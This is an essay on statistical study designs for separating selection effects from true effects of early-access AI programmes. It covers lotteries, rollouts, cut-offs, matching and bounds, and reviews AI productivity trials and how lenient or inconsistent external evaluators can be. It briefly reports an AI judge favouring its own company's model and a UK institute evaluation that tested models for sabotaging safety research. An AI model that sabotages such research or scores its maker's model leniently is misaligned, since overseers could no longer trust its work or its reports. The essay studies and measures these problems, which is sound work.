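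Partners that drop out or never use the model can bias the results in either direction, depending on whether the company counts them. Suppose half the admitted organisations would find 30 more faults a month with the model and half would find 10 more, for an average gain of 20. If the second half drop out and the company reports only on those that stayed, it will report a gain of 30. If the company instead counts every organisation it admitted, the average will understate the gain for those that used the model. For example, if 40% never use it and the rest gain an average of 20, the reported average will be 12.

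Both problems came up in the job-training study. About 40% of the people offered training dropped out, and Heckman and Smith found that adjusting for this made the estimated effects substantially larger. Some centres also left the study early. When Heckman and Smith accounted for this in combining the centres' results, the estimated effect on young women changed from negligible to a statistically significant loss.

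Partners' work can also change the results of excluded organisations. If a partner fixes a fault in open-source code that everyone uses, an excluded organisation has one fewer to find. If such fixes lower the excluded organisations' count from 10 faults a month to 8, the simple comparison between partners and excluded organisations rises from a difference of 40 to 42. The model then looks better at finding faults and the excluded organisations look worse at it, although they are safer than before.

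## Study designs that separate the two effects

To separate the two effects, a study has to estimate the results that partners would have had without the model. Studies usually base this estimate on the results of organisations that did not have the model over the same period. How much a study can prove depends mostly on why those organisations did not have it.

In this example, a company has 25 places in an early-access programme for a model that finds software faults, and 50 organisations apply and pass its checks. The company counts the serious faults each organisation fixes in a month. As before, we assume the organisations would average 30 without the model and 50 with it. The table lists eight ways to estimate that difference of 20, roughly from strongest to weakest. The last corrects for missing results, and any of the others may need it.

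| Design | Whose effect it estimates | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Qualified applicants in the draw | The draw changes nothing except access |
| Random start dates | Qualified applicants, during the rollout | Organisations don't act on a start date before it arrives |
| Random invitations | Organisations that use the model only because of the invitation | The invitation affects results only through use |
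| Cut-off on a readiness score | Applicants close to the cut-off | Nobody can nudge a score across it |
| Before-and-after comparison with a matched group | The admitted | Both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount |
| Matching alone | Admitted organisations with a close match | The records cover everything that affected both admission and results |
| Heckman's selection model | All applicants, if the effect is the same for each | Something affected admission but not results, or the unrecorded factors follow a bell curve |
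| Bounds for missing results | Organisations that would report either way | Access moves reporting in only one direction |

### A lottery and two variations

To run a lottery, the company fixes its criteria, lists all 50 applicants that meet them, and records how many faults each fixed over the past year. It then draws 25 names, gives those organisations the model, and counts the faults that all 50 fix over the same months. The winners' average minus the losers' average estimates the effect of access.

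The company should include winners that never open the model in the comparison, because dropping them would leave only the keener winners to compare with all the losers, keen or not. With only 50 applicants, chance could also put most of the banks in one group. The company can reduce this risk by ranking applicants on last year's results, pairing those next to each other in the ranking, and drawing one winner from each pair. If it thinks a power-grid operator is too important to leave to chance, it can admit the operator directly and exclude it from the comparison.

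A lottery for early access is most likely to go wrong after the draw. Some applicants who lose may get the same model through a security firm that has access, which shrinks the difference between the groups. Others may hire extra engineers to keep up, or stop answering the company's emails.

If the company can expand the programme, it can eventually admit all 50 organisations. It can put them into five groups of ten and draw lots for the order in which the groups start, two months apart. Hargreaves, Copas and colleagues (2015), in *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial*, distinguish two ways to analyse the results. A horizontal comparison is between a group's results before and after it starts, while a vertical comparison is between groups that have started and groups still waiting in the same period.

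The horizontal and vertical comparisons can produce different results. Suppose better public tools raise every group's count by 3 every two months. A group that fixed 30 faults a month while waiting would fix 53 after it started, so the horizontal comparison gives an effect of 23. The groups still waiting would by then be fixing 33, so the vertical comparison gives the correct effect of 20. Most analyses of these trials combine both comparisons and adjust for time. Hargreaves and colleagues recommend relying mainly on the months when some groups have started and others haven't, because once every group has started, no waiting groups are left for comparison.

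This design also depends on how organisations behave while they wait. *Efficient Estimation for Staggered Rollout Designs* (2021) assumes that timing is random and that expecting access does not affect results beforehand. A partner that expects the model in September might put off a difficult search in August, which would make the model look better than it is. Ideally the sites would not know their start dates, according to *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine*, but they may want to know so that they can prepare. Waiting organisations also tend to drop out unless somebody keeps in touch with them.

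With AI, the product also changes during the study. Project Glasswing's partners started with Mythos Preview in April 2026, and Anthropic had at least two newer versions by November. In a rollout that long, the first and last groups would start with different models.

There is also an ethical objection to making defenders wait. Hargreaves and colleagues think that delaying a treatment only to measure its effect is unjustified unless there is real doubt about its benefit. They think the case for randomising the order is strongest when the treatment has to be introduced in stages anyway. Early-access programmes often expand in stages. When Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Glasswing in June, it could have randomly assigned start dates among those it considered equally urgent.

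Random invitations suit a model that is open to any qualified organisation but that few have tried. The company invites a random half of the qualified organisations and compares all those it invited with the rest. *Power calculations*, a guide from J-PAL, a research centre known for randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes, suggests this design for cases where withholding a programme would be hard to defend.

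Suppose 20% of uninvited organisations and 60% of invited ones use the model, and the uninvited find an average of 30 faults a month while the invited find 34. The invitation raised use by 40 percentage points and the average number of faults found by 4 a month. If it affected results only by getting organisations to use the model, the whole gain came from the 40% that used it because they were invited. Using the model helped those organisations find an average of 4 ÷ 0.4 = 10 more faults a month.

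The estimate of 10 doesn't apply to organisations that would have used the model anyway, which may be keener and gain more. It also assumes that the invitation didn't put any organisation off using the model. A more likely problem is that the invitation affects the results in some other way. If it includes an engineer's visit that helps every invited organisation fix 2 extra faults, only the other 2 come from the model, and the true effect on organisations that used it because they were invited is 2 ÷ 0.4 = 5. Dividing by 0.4 turns the visit's 2 faults into an error of 5, and the error would be larger if the invitation had persuaded a smaller share of organisations to use the model.

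### A cut-off on the readiness score

A company that wants to choose the readiest applicants can still learn something about the effect of access if it scores every applicant out of 100 before deciding, admits all those with at least 70 and no one else, and compares those just above the line with those just below. An organisation with 71 is probably much like one with 69, except that it got the model. Thistlethwaite and Campbell introduced this method in 1960, according to *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021). Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik (2019), in *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs*, consider it one of the most credible methods that don't need an experiment.

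The estimate holds for organisations with scores near 70. The best-prepared partners might gain far more and the least prepared far less. But if the company is considering lowering the cutoff to 65, it most needs to know about applicants near 70.

The comparison fails if people can move a score across the cutoff of 70. A sales manager might add two points to a favourite customer's 69, or an applicant who knows the rule might hire one more certified tester to raise its score. *Manipulation-Robust Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2020) describes manipulation as a gap between the observed score and the score an applicant would have had if nothing depended on it. Many applicants at 70 and 71, with few at 68 and 69, are a warning sign of manipulation.

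Applicants who narrowly miss a real admission cutoff can often meet it later, which limits how long they can be compared with those who were admitted. For example, some small firms need a business registration at least a year old to join the Red Team tier of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. A researcher could compare firms registered 11 and 13 months ago, but the younger firm can reapply in a month, so the comparison would cover only a few weeks of access. The sample would also be small, since of 50 applicants, perhaps five would fall close to the cutoff on each side.

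### Comparing changes over time

Most programmes choose partners by judgement, so they have no lottery or strict cut-off for researchers to use. The next best option is to find similar organisations outside the programme and compare how much each group changed. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Suppose the partners went from 26 faults a month to 50 and the matched group went from 18 to 22. The partners' own change, 24, includes any improvement that was happening everywhere. The difference between the groups afterwards, 28, includes the partners' initial lead of 8. Subtracting the matched group's change from the partners' change gives 24 − 4 = 20.

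This is right if the partners would also have gained 4 without the model, an assumption researchers call parallel trends. They can't test it directly, because they can't observe the partners without the model, but they can check whether the two groups were changing at the same rate before the partners got it. The assumption looks reasonable if the partners' lead had been steady at 8 for two years, but not if it had been growing by one fault a month, because then the partners were already pulling ahead.

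With only 25 partners and noisy results, this check could easily miss a growing lead. If researchers publish only when the check finds nothing, the published studies will include those where noise hid the problem. *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025) notes that recent work has warned against using the check in this way.

*Using Pre-Trends for Inference in Difference-in-Differences* (2026) describes several better uses for the earlier data. Some researchers require evidence that any earlier drift was too small to matter. Rambachan and Roth instead assume a limit on how much worse the drift could have become after the programme began, and report a range. For example, suppose the partners' lead had never changed by more than 3 over a comparable period. If we assume the same limit held during the programme, an estimate of 20 becomes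 a range of 17 to 23.

The 2026 paper also proposes a test that ranks the latest change in the lead against earlier changes. The latest of 20 monthly changes would be the largest by chance about once in 20 times, provided the earlier months are a fair guide to the latest one.

Timing can undermine all of these methods. People often enter job training just after a temporary drop in earnings, and their earnings would have recovered anyway. This drop is known as the Ashenfelter dip (Imbens and Xu, 2024, *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*). Similarly, a bank that applies for early access just after a very bad quarter would probably improve with or without the model. The opposite can happen if a company admits a bank because the bank has just hired a strong security team.

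### Matching without earlier results

Matching alone compares results at one point in time. For each partner, the researcher looks for an organisation outside the programme of the same size and industry, with similar staff and software. Some researchers instead match on the estimated chance of admission, based on all recorded characteristics. Both approaches assume that admission is random among organisations that match on these records.

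Matching admitted partners with similar applicants who were rejected assumes that the records show every relevant difference between them. That is hard to believe when a company chooses its partners carefully. If two hospitals look identical on paper and the company admitted only one, it may have noticed something the records leave out, such as an energetic head of security. And if the company admitted all the best-prepared applicants, there are no similar rejected applicants to compare them with.

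The classic test of matching and similar methods used a job-training trial from the 1970s. Robert LaLonde kept the people randomly assigned to training but replaced the trial's control group with people from national surveys. In the trial, training raised men's yearly earnings by about $886. With the survey groups, the statistical adjustments common at the time often showed large losses. The groups were very different to begin with. The men in the trial had earned about $3,000 in 1975, while those in the two surveys had earned about $14,000 and $19,000.

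In 1999 Dehejia and Wahba reanalysed men from the same trial whose earlier earnings were also on record. They kept only the survey members who resembled the trainees, and came close to the trial's result for this group, a gain of $1,794. This suggested that matching could work. Imbens and Xu have since found that modern methods mostly agree with one another once the groups are comparable. But they also ran placebo tests, in which they estimated the programme's "effect" on something it can't have changed, such as earnings before the training. The methods generally failed these tests, so several methods can agree and still share the same hidden error.

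Placebo tests are easy to run for an early-access programme. If the matching works, partners and their matches should have fixed about the same number of faults in the year before anyone had the model.

### Heckman's selection model

Matching doesn't account for what the company knew about an applicant but didn't record. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, tried to correct for such factors in studying women's work, where researchers see wages only for women who have jobs. He treated the resulting bias as a missing variable that a researcher could estimate and add to the equation.

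A version for programmes has two steps. The first uses the records to estimate each applicant's chance of admission. The second predicts results from the same records and from admission, with one extra term for what the decision suggests about unrecorded strengths. If those strengths follow a bell curve, the term is

φ(z) ÷ Φ(z) for an admitted applicant, and −φ(z) ÷ (1 − Φ(z)) for a rejected one,

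where Φ(z) is the estimated chance of admission and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at that point.

An applicant admitted with a 90% chance has a term of only 0.20, because its records largely account for the decision. One admitted with a 50% chance has a term of 0.80, because it was more likely to have had something in its favour that the records don't show. One rejected despite a 90% chance has a term of −1.75. The second step estimates how strongly this term correlates with results. The remaining difference in results between admitted and rejected applicants is the estimated programme effect.

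The method works best with something that affected admission but did not otherwise influence results, such as a website crash that made an applicant miss the deadline. These accidents are rare, and most things that help an applicant get in, like skilled staff, also help it fix faults. Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, had the same difficulty with data on Job Corps, an American training programme for poor young people. Every characteristic that predicted who had a job could plausibly affect wages too.

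Without such an accident, the answer depends on the unrecorded factors following the assumed curve, which nobody can check. LaLonde also tried Heckman's two-step correction. It brought the estimates somewhat closer to the trial's results, but they still varied widely with the choice of variables.

### Bounds when partners drop out

Even a lottery can produce a biased comparison if some organisations stop reporting. Suppose 20 of the 25 winners report, with an average of 50 faults, and 16 of the 25 losers report, with an average of 30. Winning seems to have kept four organisations in the study that would otherwise have left. They could be unusually good or bad at finding faults, and nobody knows which of the 20 they are.

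Lee handles this by trimming the winners' results. The four make up a fifth of the winners that reported, so the researcher averages the winners' results once without the lowest fifth and once without the highest fifth. If those averages are 55 and 45, the effect lies between 45 − 30 = 15 and 55 − 30 = 25, leaving aside the uncertainty of a small sample.

A more cautious researcher could fill every gap with the best or worst possible result. If a monthly count can be anything from 0 to 100, the range in this example would be about −15 to 41, which is nearly useless. For Job Corps wages four years after the draw, filling the gaps with extreme values also gave a very wide range, from a large loss to a large gain (−0.75 to 0.80 on a logarithmic scale). By trimming instead, Lee ruled out effects below −3.7% and above 11.2%.

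The narrower range applies only to organisations that would have reported whether they won or lost. It also assumes that winning never made anyone stop reporting, though a partner might well stop if the model produced more false alarms than its staff could handle. Under the same assumption, there is no bias if winners and losers report at the same rate. Following up with losers to get their figures is therefore often more useful than a sophisticated analysis later.

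### From the first partners to later users

All these designs estimate the effect for some group of applicants, but the company usually wants to know the effect for people who haven't applied yet. It can prepare to estimate that by admitting partners at several levels of readiness and measuring the effect at each level. Suppose the 50 applicants in the lottery divide as follows.

| Readiness | Applicants in the lottery | Share of all eligible organisations | Effect |
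|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30 | 5% | 20 |
| Middle | 14 | 25% | 12 |
| Low | 6 | 70% | 5 |

The average effect in the lottery is about 16. To estimate the average over all eligible organisations, the researcher weights the effect at each level by that level's share of the eligible population: 0.05 × 20 + 0.25 × 12 + 0.70 × 5 = 7.5.

The reweighted figure is fragile because 70% of its weight comes from six organisations, three winners and three losers. With results as variable as those in the next part of this section, a study would reliably detect only a population effect of about 33 or more. If the 50 applicants had been representative of the population, the threshold would have been about 16. A company that cares about later users should therefore reserve places for less ready organisations and draw lots within each level of readiness.

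If an organisation declines, the company can replace it with another from the same level, as *Using Survey Data to Obtain More Representative Site Samples for Impact Studies* suggests. This requires data on every eligible organisation, including those that never applied.

When there are only a few places, choosing partners for how informative they are may work better than choosing them at random. Gechter, Hirano and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity*, studied where to test mobile-money programmes in South Asia. Policies based on the sites their method rated most informative did much better than policies based on randomly chosen sites or on the sites with the largest expected effects. Choosing by largest expected effect is close to how early-access programmes choose partners. *Experimental Site Selection under Directional Distribution Shifts* proposes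 that researchers say beforehand how they expect later users to differ, and choose sites that protect against the worst case. For an AI company, the obvious difference is that later users will be less skilled.

Reweighting cannot work if the programme admitted no unready partners, because there are no observations of them to weight. An analyst might reweight the high and middle levels alone, get 13.3, and mistakenly present it as the average for everyone, when the true figure is 7.5. The size of this error depends on the share of the population that is missing, here 70%, and on how much the effect for that group differs from the effect for the rest.

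*Covariate Selection for Generalizing Experimental Results* (2019) describes two ways to handle this problem. One is to extrapolate with a model, for example by assuming that the effect keeps falling with readiness at the same rate. The other is to limit the claim to the kinds of organisation that had some chance of taking part. The second is more honest for a first wave of partners, but the narrower claim is less interesting to announce.

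A researcher can also show how much the missing group could change the result. Lu and Basu (2024), in *Addressing Positivity Violations in Extending Inference to a Target Population*, did this for trials of opioid addiction treatments. They described the types of patients of whom the trials had included few or none, then tested how far the overall result could change. In our example, if the unready organisations would gain anywhere from 0 to 12, the average gain across all organisations is between 4 and 12.4. *Overlap violations in external validity* (2024) adds a benchmark by leaving out a group that the study included and measuring how much the result changes.

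None of this corrects for differences that nobody recorded. Allcott's energy-saving forecasts remained too high even after detailed adjustments of this kind.

### How many partners a study needs

Early-access programmes are small, and organisations vary a lot. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The smallest effect that meets this standard is roughly

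2.8 × √( σ² ÷ (P × (1 − P) × N) ),

where N is the number of organisations, P is the share that get the model, and σ is the standard deviation of their results. The multiplier of 2.8, which Jakiela, in *Power Calculations*, also uses, comes from adding the two safety margins (1.96 and 0.84).

Suppose σ is 20 faults a month, so that when the average is 30, many organisations fix as few as 10 or as many as 50. With 25 winners and 25 losers, the smallest effect the lottery could reliably detect is 2.8 × √(400 ÷ 12.5), or about 16. That is enough to detect the effect of 20 in the main example, but detecting an effect of 10 would take about 64 organisations in each group.

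If the true effect were 10, the small lottery would have only about a 40% chance of producing a statistically significant result. A positive estimate would have to be above 11 to be significant, so every significant positive result would overstate the effect. A company that announced only its significant results would therefore exaggerate the effect, even if the draw were fair.

Adding losers helps, because the company only has to count their faults. With 25 winners and 75 losers, the detectable effect falls to about 13. With only 25 winners, though, it would not fall below about 11 even if there were thousands of losers.

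Adjusting for earlier results helps more. If last year's count correlates at 0.8 with this year's, the adjustment cuts the unexplained standard deviation from 20 to 12. The original 50 organisations are then enough to detect an effect of about 9.5.

The other designs usually need more organisations. If random invitations raise use by 40 percentage points, a study needs 1 ÷ 0.4² = 6.25 times as many organisations, or about 400 in each group to detect an effect of 10. A study comparing five applicants on each side of a cut-off would reliably detect only an effect of about 35 or more.

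### Randomising people and tasks

If a company has too few partners to compare, it can randomise within each one. If each of the 25 partners has 40 engineers, the company can give the model to a random 20 in each. Colleagues share the same software, managers and budget, so differences between partners largely cancel out, and the study compares 1,000 people instead of 50 organisations.

Measuring more people helps much less when the company assigns whole partners rather than individuals, because engineers at the same firm tend to have similar results. In a J-PAL example with 50 people per group and only 7% of the variation in results between groups, randomly assigning groups instead of individuals doubles the smallest detectable effect. Detecting the same effect would then take about four times as many people.

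A partner could also randomize by task, assigning each new fault report at random to be handled with or without the model, and compare how long the fixes take. This works well for short, separate tasks, but badly if engineers learn tricks from the model and then use them on tasks they are meant to do without it.

Studies that randomise within partner organisations answer a narrower question than a lottery among organisations. They measure how much the model helps an engineer or speeds up a fix, but a hospital's directors may want to know whether the hospital is safer. An engineer might find faults twice as fast without the hospital patching any more of them. Randomising within partners also does not remove site selection bias.

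Spillovers can push the estimate either way. Suppose half the engineers on a team get the model, and engineers fix 5 faults a week without it and 8 with it. If those with the model share what they find and lift their colleagues to 6, the measured difference is 2 instead of 3, so the model looks weaker because it also helped the engineers without it. But if they send their colleagues so many reports to check that the colleagues drop to 4, the measured difference rises to 4, while the average gain across the whole team is only 1.

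When people work closely together, it is safer to randomise whole teams, or whole organisations if partners share code. This leaves fewer units to compare. A company can also randomise access within some teams and give other teams no access to the model, to measure how much colleagues affect each other.

### Several evaluators, the same models

The same problem arises with external evaluators. If one evaluator gives Model X a good safety report and another gives Model Y a poor one, X may be safer or its evaluator may be more lenient. Suppose both evaluators test both models and score them out of 100 for safety.

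| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator A | 70 | 60 |
| Evaluator B | 62 | 52 |

X scores 10 points higher on safety than Y with either evaluator, and A gives each model 8 points more than B does. If X's developer had hired only A and Y's developer only B, the public would have seen scores of 70 and 52, a gap nearly twice the real difference. With the evaluators swapped, the public would have seen 62 and 60 and concluded that the models were about equally safe.

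Testing every combination also lets a researcher look for favouritism. If A gave X 80 instead of 70, while still scoring Y 8 points higher than B did, A's score for X would be 10 points higher than A's usual leniency would predict. That might be favouritism, or A might be better at testing models like X.

*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) applied this logic to AI judges. OpenAI's judge was about 11 percentage points more lenient toward OpenAI's own GPT-5.5 than its treatment of other companies' models would predict. A related estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero favouritism. The study also found a problem with barring judges from scoring their own company's model, because a different panel then scores each model and some panels are stricter than others. The same problem would arise with human evaluators if conflict-of-interest rules barred each of them from evaluating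 a different company.

Differences between evaluators can have causes other than leniency. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) kept the same AI judge and changed only its instructions. The judge rated between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's answers as harmful, depending on the instructions. Most of the variation came from rewording the instructions without changing their structure.

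Government institutes have come closest to the full design. In a pilot reported by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. On school mathematics problems, the model at first scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in Britain's and 96.4% in the United States'. The teams compared code and logs and traced the gap to how their software read the answers and how much it let the model write. The score in Singapore's test then rose to 96.2%.

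On a reading test, the three institutes got scores of 73.3, 77.5 and 82.7. The American team had spent more time on its instructions to the model and had asked it to reason step by step. None of the results was wrong, because the teams had chosen to put in different amounts of effort. A company that could choose among these institutes could therefore have chosen its score, even if every institute was honest.

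The pilot tested only one model, so it couldn't show whether the American approach would raise every model's score or just Llama's. The network's third exercise used more models. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise's cybersecurity part, in which the British, European and Australian teams ran the same two open models on the same two sets of hacking tasks. They began from a common setup, with ten attempts at each task, then varied one setting at a time.

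In a statistical analysis that separated the influences, the choice of task set mattered most, and one of the AI models tended to do better than the other. Changing the instructions or removing a tool made no clear difference. Raising the randomness of the answers hurt one model's performance but not the other's, a difference that testing only one model would not have revealed. The teams divided up the settings and the analysis to save resources, so the exercise separates the effects of models from those of settings better than from those of evaluators.

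The number of names on a joint report can also overstate the number of independent tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined all three of the network's published exercises and found that the institutes leading each one also ran the models. For the third exercise, Kenya's institute wrote new fraud tasks and translated material into Kiswahili, but there is no record of it running a model. If ten countries checked one team's output, they would catch some mistakes, but they would mostly share that team's choices.

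Secrecy is the main obstacle to doing this with unreleased models, because each extra evaluator is another organisation that could leak them. The two institute exercises avoided this problem by using open models, at least for the parts where several teams ran the tests. Access may also differ between models. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested for sabotage of safety research and could read the full chain of thought of Anthropic's models but not of GPT-5. Different results for the two companies' models could therefore be partly due to what the evaluator could see.

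The next obstacle is the amount of work. Having three evaluators each test four models requires 12 evaluations, and each may take a skilled team weeks. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 6 points, four models would let a researcher reliably detect a difference in generosity between two evaluators only if it was about 12 points or more. By the time enough models had come out to detect a smaller difference, the evaluators would have changed their staff and methods.

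With three evaluators and three models, a partial design would need six evaluations instead of nine. Evaluator A could test models 1 and 2, B models 2 and 3, and C models 3 and 1. Every pair of evaluators then shares a model, so their scores can be put on one scale. This design protects less against favouritism, because it relies on each evaluator being about equally generous to every model.

Evaluators could also practise on older public models, which they can test without any company's confidential information. This would reveal differences in skill and method, but probably not whether an evaluator is lenient toward a company that might invite it back, since nobody has much to lose from a harsh report on an old model. Evaluators who know that others are testing the same model may also take more care, as the re-checks of pollution auditors in Gujarat suggest. That is good for safety, but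 it would make the study understate how lenient evaluators are when they work alone.

### What to record before admission

Most of these designs are impossible to add once a programme has started, because they depend on facts that people forget or reinterpret after they know who did well. Before it admits anyone, a company should record:

- every applicant, including those it rejects, with the date and its score on each part of readiness
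- the admission rule, how it made any random draw, and the reason for each exception
- at least a year of monthly results for every applicant, counted in the same way
- which other AI tools each applicant already uses
- the main result it will report, and the date on which it will measure it
- how many eligible organisations there are at each level of readiness, including those that didn't apply

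For evaluators, the equivalent is a list of the groups the company considered, the model versions and access it gave each one, and each evaluator's first scores, from before it discussed results with anyone. The institutes' pilot is informative partly because its report shows Singapore's original 89.9% beside the corrected figure.

The later results of rejected applicants are the hardest records to get, because those applicants have no obligation to share them. The company should use the application form to ask all applicants to agree to share later results, before they know the outcome. It could also offer rejected applicants something in return, such as a place in the next wave if they keep sending their results.

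## What studies of AI at work show about selection

Nobody seems to have published a study of an early-access programme based on records like these. The closest evidence comes from studies of AI in ordinary jobs, where researchers sometimes used a lottery and sometimes had to rely on volunteers. Most of these studies cover coding assistants or office software, and the older tools are far weaker than today's, so their measured effects are now mainly of historical interest. The selection problems still apply, and one of them has been getting worse.

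### Developers who would not work without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial by METR in which 16 developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they had known for five years on average. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or prohibit AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and tasks took 19% longer (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

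Every developer worked under both conditions, so differences in skill between developers can't explain the result. But the result is weak evidence about other programmers, because it comes from only 16 people working on mature projects they knew well.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including AI agents. The trial covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). METR also warned that these figures were an unreliable signal of how much AI was helping developers.

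Selection problems arose before tasks were randomly assigned. More developers than before refused to take part, because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people.

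Holding back tasks can greatly distort a trial's result. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would take equally long without AI, and AI saves 10% of the time on 80 of them and 90% on the other 20. The average saving is 26%. If the developer submits only the 80, the trial will show a saving of 10%, even if tasks are assigned at random.

Selection continued after tasks were randomly assigned. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks that they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the slowest of these tasks, the finished ones would make working without AI look faster than it is. Developers also found it hard to record their time when they worked on something else while an agent was running.

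METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than its estimates, but calls the data very weak evidence of how much larger. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a speedup of about 20% under deliberately generous assumptions about the missing tasks and developers, compared with about 6% in METR's overall data. Its author doesn't offer 20% as a best guess, but it is a useful indication of how much selection could have lowered METR's estimate.

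METR lost the developers keenest on AI because they might have had to work without it. Early-access results are likely to have the opposite bias, because the programmes tend to admit organisations that are keen on AI.

METR's proposed remedies include shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, and tasks chosen by the researchers. If researchers chose the tasks, developers could not hold back the ones where AI helps most, but the tasks might not resemble their usual work. METR also considered randomly assigning developers, rather than individual tasks, to work with or without AI. That would reduce the incentive to hold tasks back, but it would also give developers even more reason not to sign up.

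### Lotteries inside companies that volunteered

Microsoft ran into a similar problem in 2023, during a trial that gave a random half of 1,746 developers access to GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as a programmer typed. The company ended the trial early because developers in the other half were asking for the tool. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combines this trial with another of 320 developers at Accenture and a rollout at an unnamed electronics manufacturer, which invited about 3,000 developers on randomised dates.

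Only 8.5% of the developers Microsoft picked by lottery for access to Copilot signed up in the first two weeks, and two reminders months later raised this to 42.5%. Because so many did not sign up, the researchers treated the lottery as a random invitation and estimated the effect on developers who used Copilot because they were invited. These developers completed about 26% more pull requests (packages of code changes submitted for review) each week. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 46%. Across the Microsoft and Accenture trials, developers who were offered the tool produced only about 5% more, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

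Cui and colleagues also estimated the effect without relying on the lottery, by comparing how output changed among developers who had adopted Copilot and those who had not. The table shows both estimates for pull requests, with standard errors in brackets.

| Company | Comparing adopters with others over time | Using the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 8% (2) | 27% (13) |
| Accenture | 53% (9) | 18% (19) |
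| Unnamed manufacturer | 2% (2) | 54% (43) |
| Combined | 6% (2) | 26% (10) |

The ordinary comparison gave a lower figure than the lottery at Microsoft and a much higher one at Accenture. Someone who had seen only the Accenture result might have concluded that such comparisons always exaggerate, and adjusted the Microsoft figure in the wrong direction. The gaps aren't a clean measure of the selection effect, though, because the lottery estimates are very noisy, especially at the manufacturer, and the two methods cover somewhat different people. The ordinary comparison includes developers who would have adopted Copilot without an invitation.

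The lotteries do not remove site selection bias. The companies ran the trials for their own purposes and then agreed to share the data, and one of them, Microsoft, owns GitHub. Cui and colleagues argue that the results should apply well elsewhere because they come from almost 5,000 developers doing their regular jobs. That is a good reason to prefer these trials to laboratory tasks, but with only three companies, they show little about how results differ between companies.

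The combined result also depends on which trials are included. Accenture abandoned another experiment after a layoff that affected 42% of the participants. The estimated effect in that experiment was a 39% fall in pull requests, with a standard error nearly as large. Including it lowers the combined effect from 26% to 21%.

A larger trial, *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), studied 7,137 office workers at 66 companies between September 2023 and October 2024. Half received a licence for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Microsoft's email, meeting and document software. Those with a licence spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, but no less time in meetings.

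Workers who became regular Copilot users because of the licence saved an estimated 3.6 hours a week, or 31% of their email time. This estimate may be somewhat too high, because it credits the whole saving to people who used Copilot in at least half the weeks, and occasional users presumably saved some time too.

Two rounds of selection came before the lottery. Microsoft's marketing team recruited the companies, all large and all interested in adopting Copilot early. Each company then recruited its own workers, and Dillon and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have picked people likely to be enthusiastic. The results therefore can't show what a reluctant company or an uninterested employee would gain.

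Copilot use varied widely even among these willing companies. The average worker with a licence used it in 6.3% of the weeks at one company and 75% at another. Workers' employer explained about 26% of the variation in use, compared with 12% for their earlier work habits and less than 5% for their industry. The researchers couldn't observe the likely reasons for the differences between companies, such as training or management. Unrecorded differences like these would also limit what anyone could infer from a few early-access partners.

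### Comparing early users with later ones

Companies often introduce a tool in stages without randomly choosing who gets it first. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied customer-support agents whose employer gave an AI assistant to some of them before others. Productivity rose by 14%, according to Cui and colleagues. CRS, the research service of the US Congress, notes in *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work* that less experienced agents improved more.

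The agents still waiting for the assistant served as the comparison group. But the order in which agents got it was not random, so something else, such as a new manager, could have made the first agents improve at the same time. The gain might also differ at a company with different customers or worse training.

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) tracked tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers who could choose whether to try GitHub's Copilot CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code in early 2026. The odds of trying Copilot CLI were about three times as high for engineers in groups where more than a quarter of colleagues already used it. They were 34% higher for engineers who already created at least two pull requests a week than for those who created none. Simply comparing users with non-users would therefore have credited the agents with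 output that busy engineers were producing anyway.

To deal with this, the researchers studied engineers who used either agent in the week of 5 January and already merged code regularly. They predicted how many pull requests these engineers would have merged without the agents, based on their past output and that of colleagues who never used either one. Over nearly four months, the engineers merged 24% more than predicted, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%.

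They also ran a placebo test, treating October 2025 as the rollout date. The estimated effect was −1.1%, close to the expected zero, but the interval ran from −10.6% to 8.6%, so the test could have missed a moderate existing difference. The test also can't rule out something that happened only to the early users after January, such as a product launch. The 24% applies to people who started in the first week, who may well have gained more than those who needed persuading.

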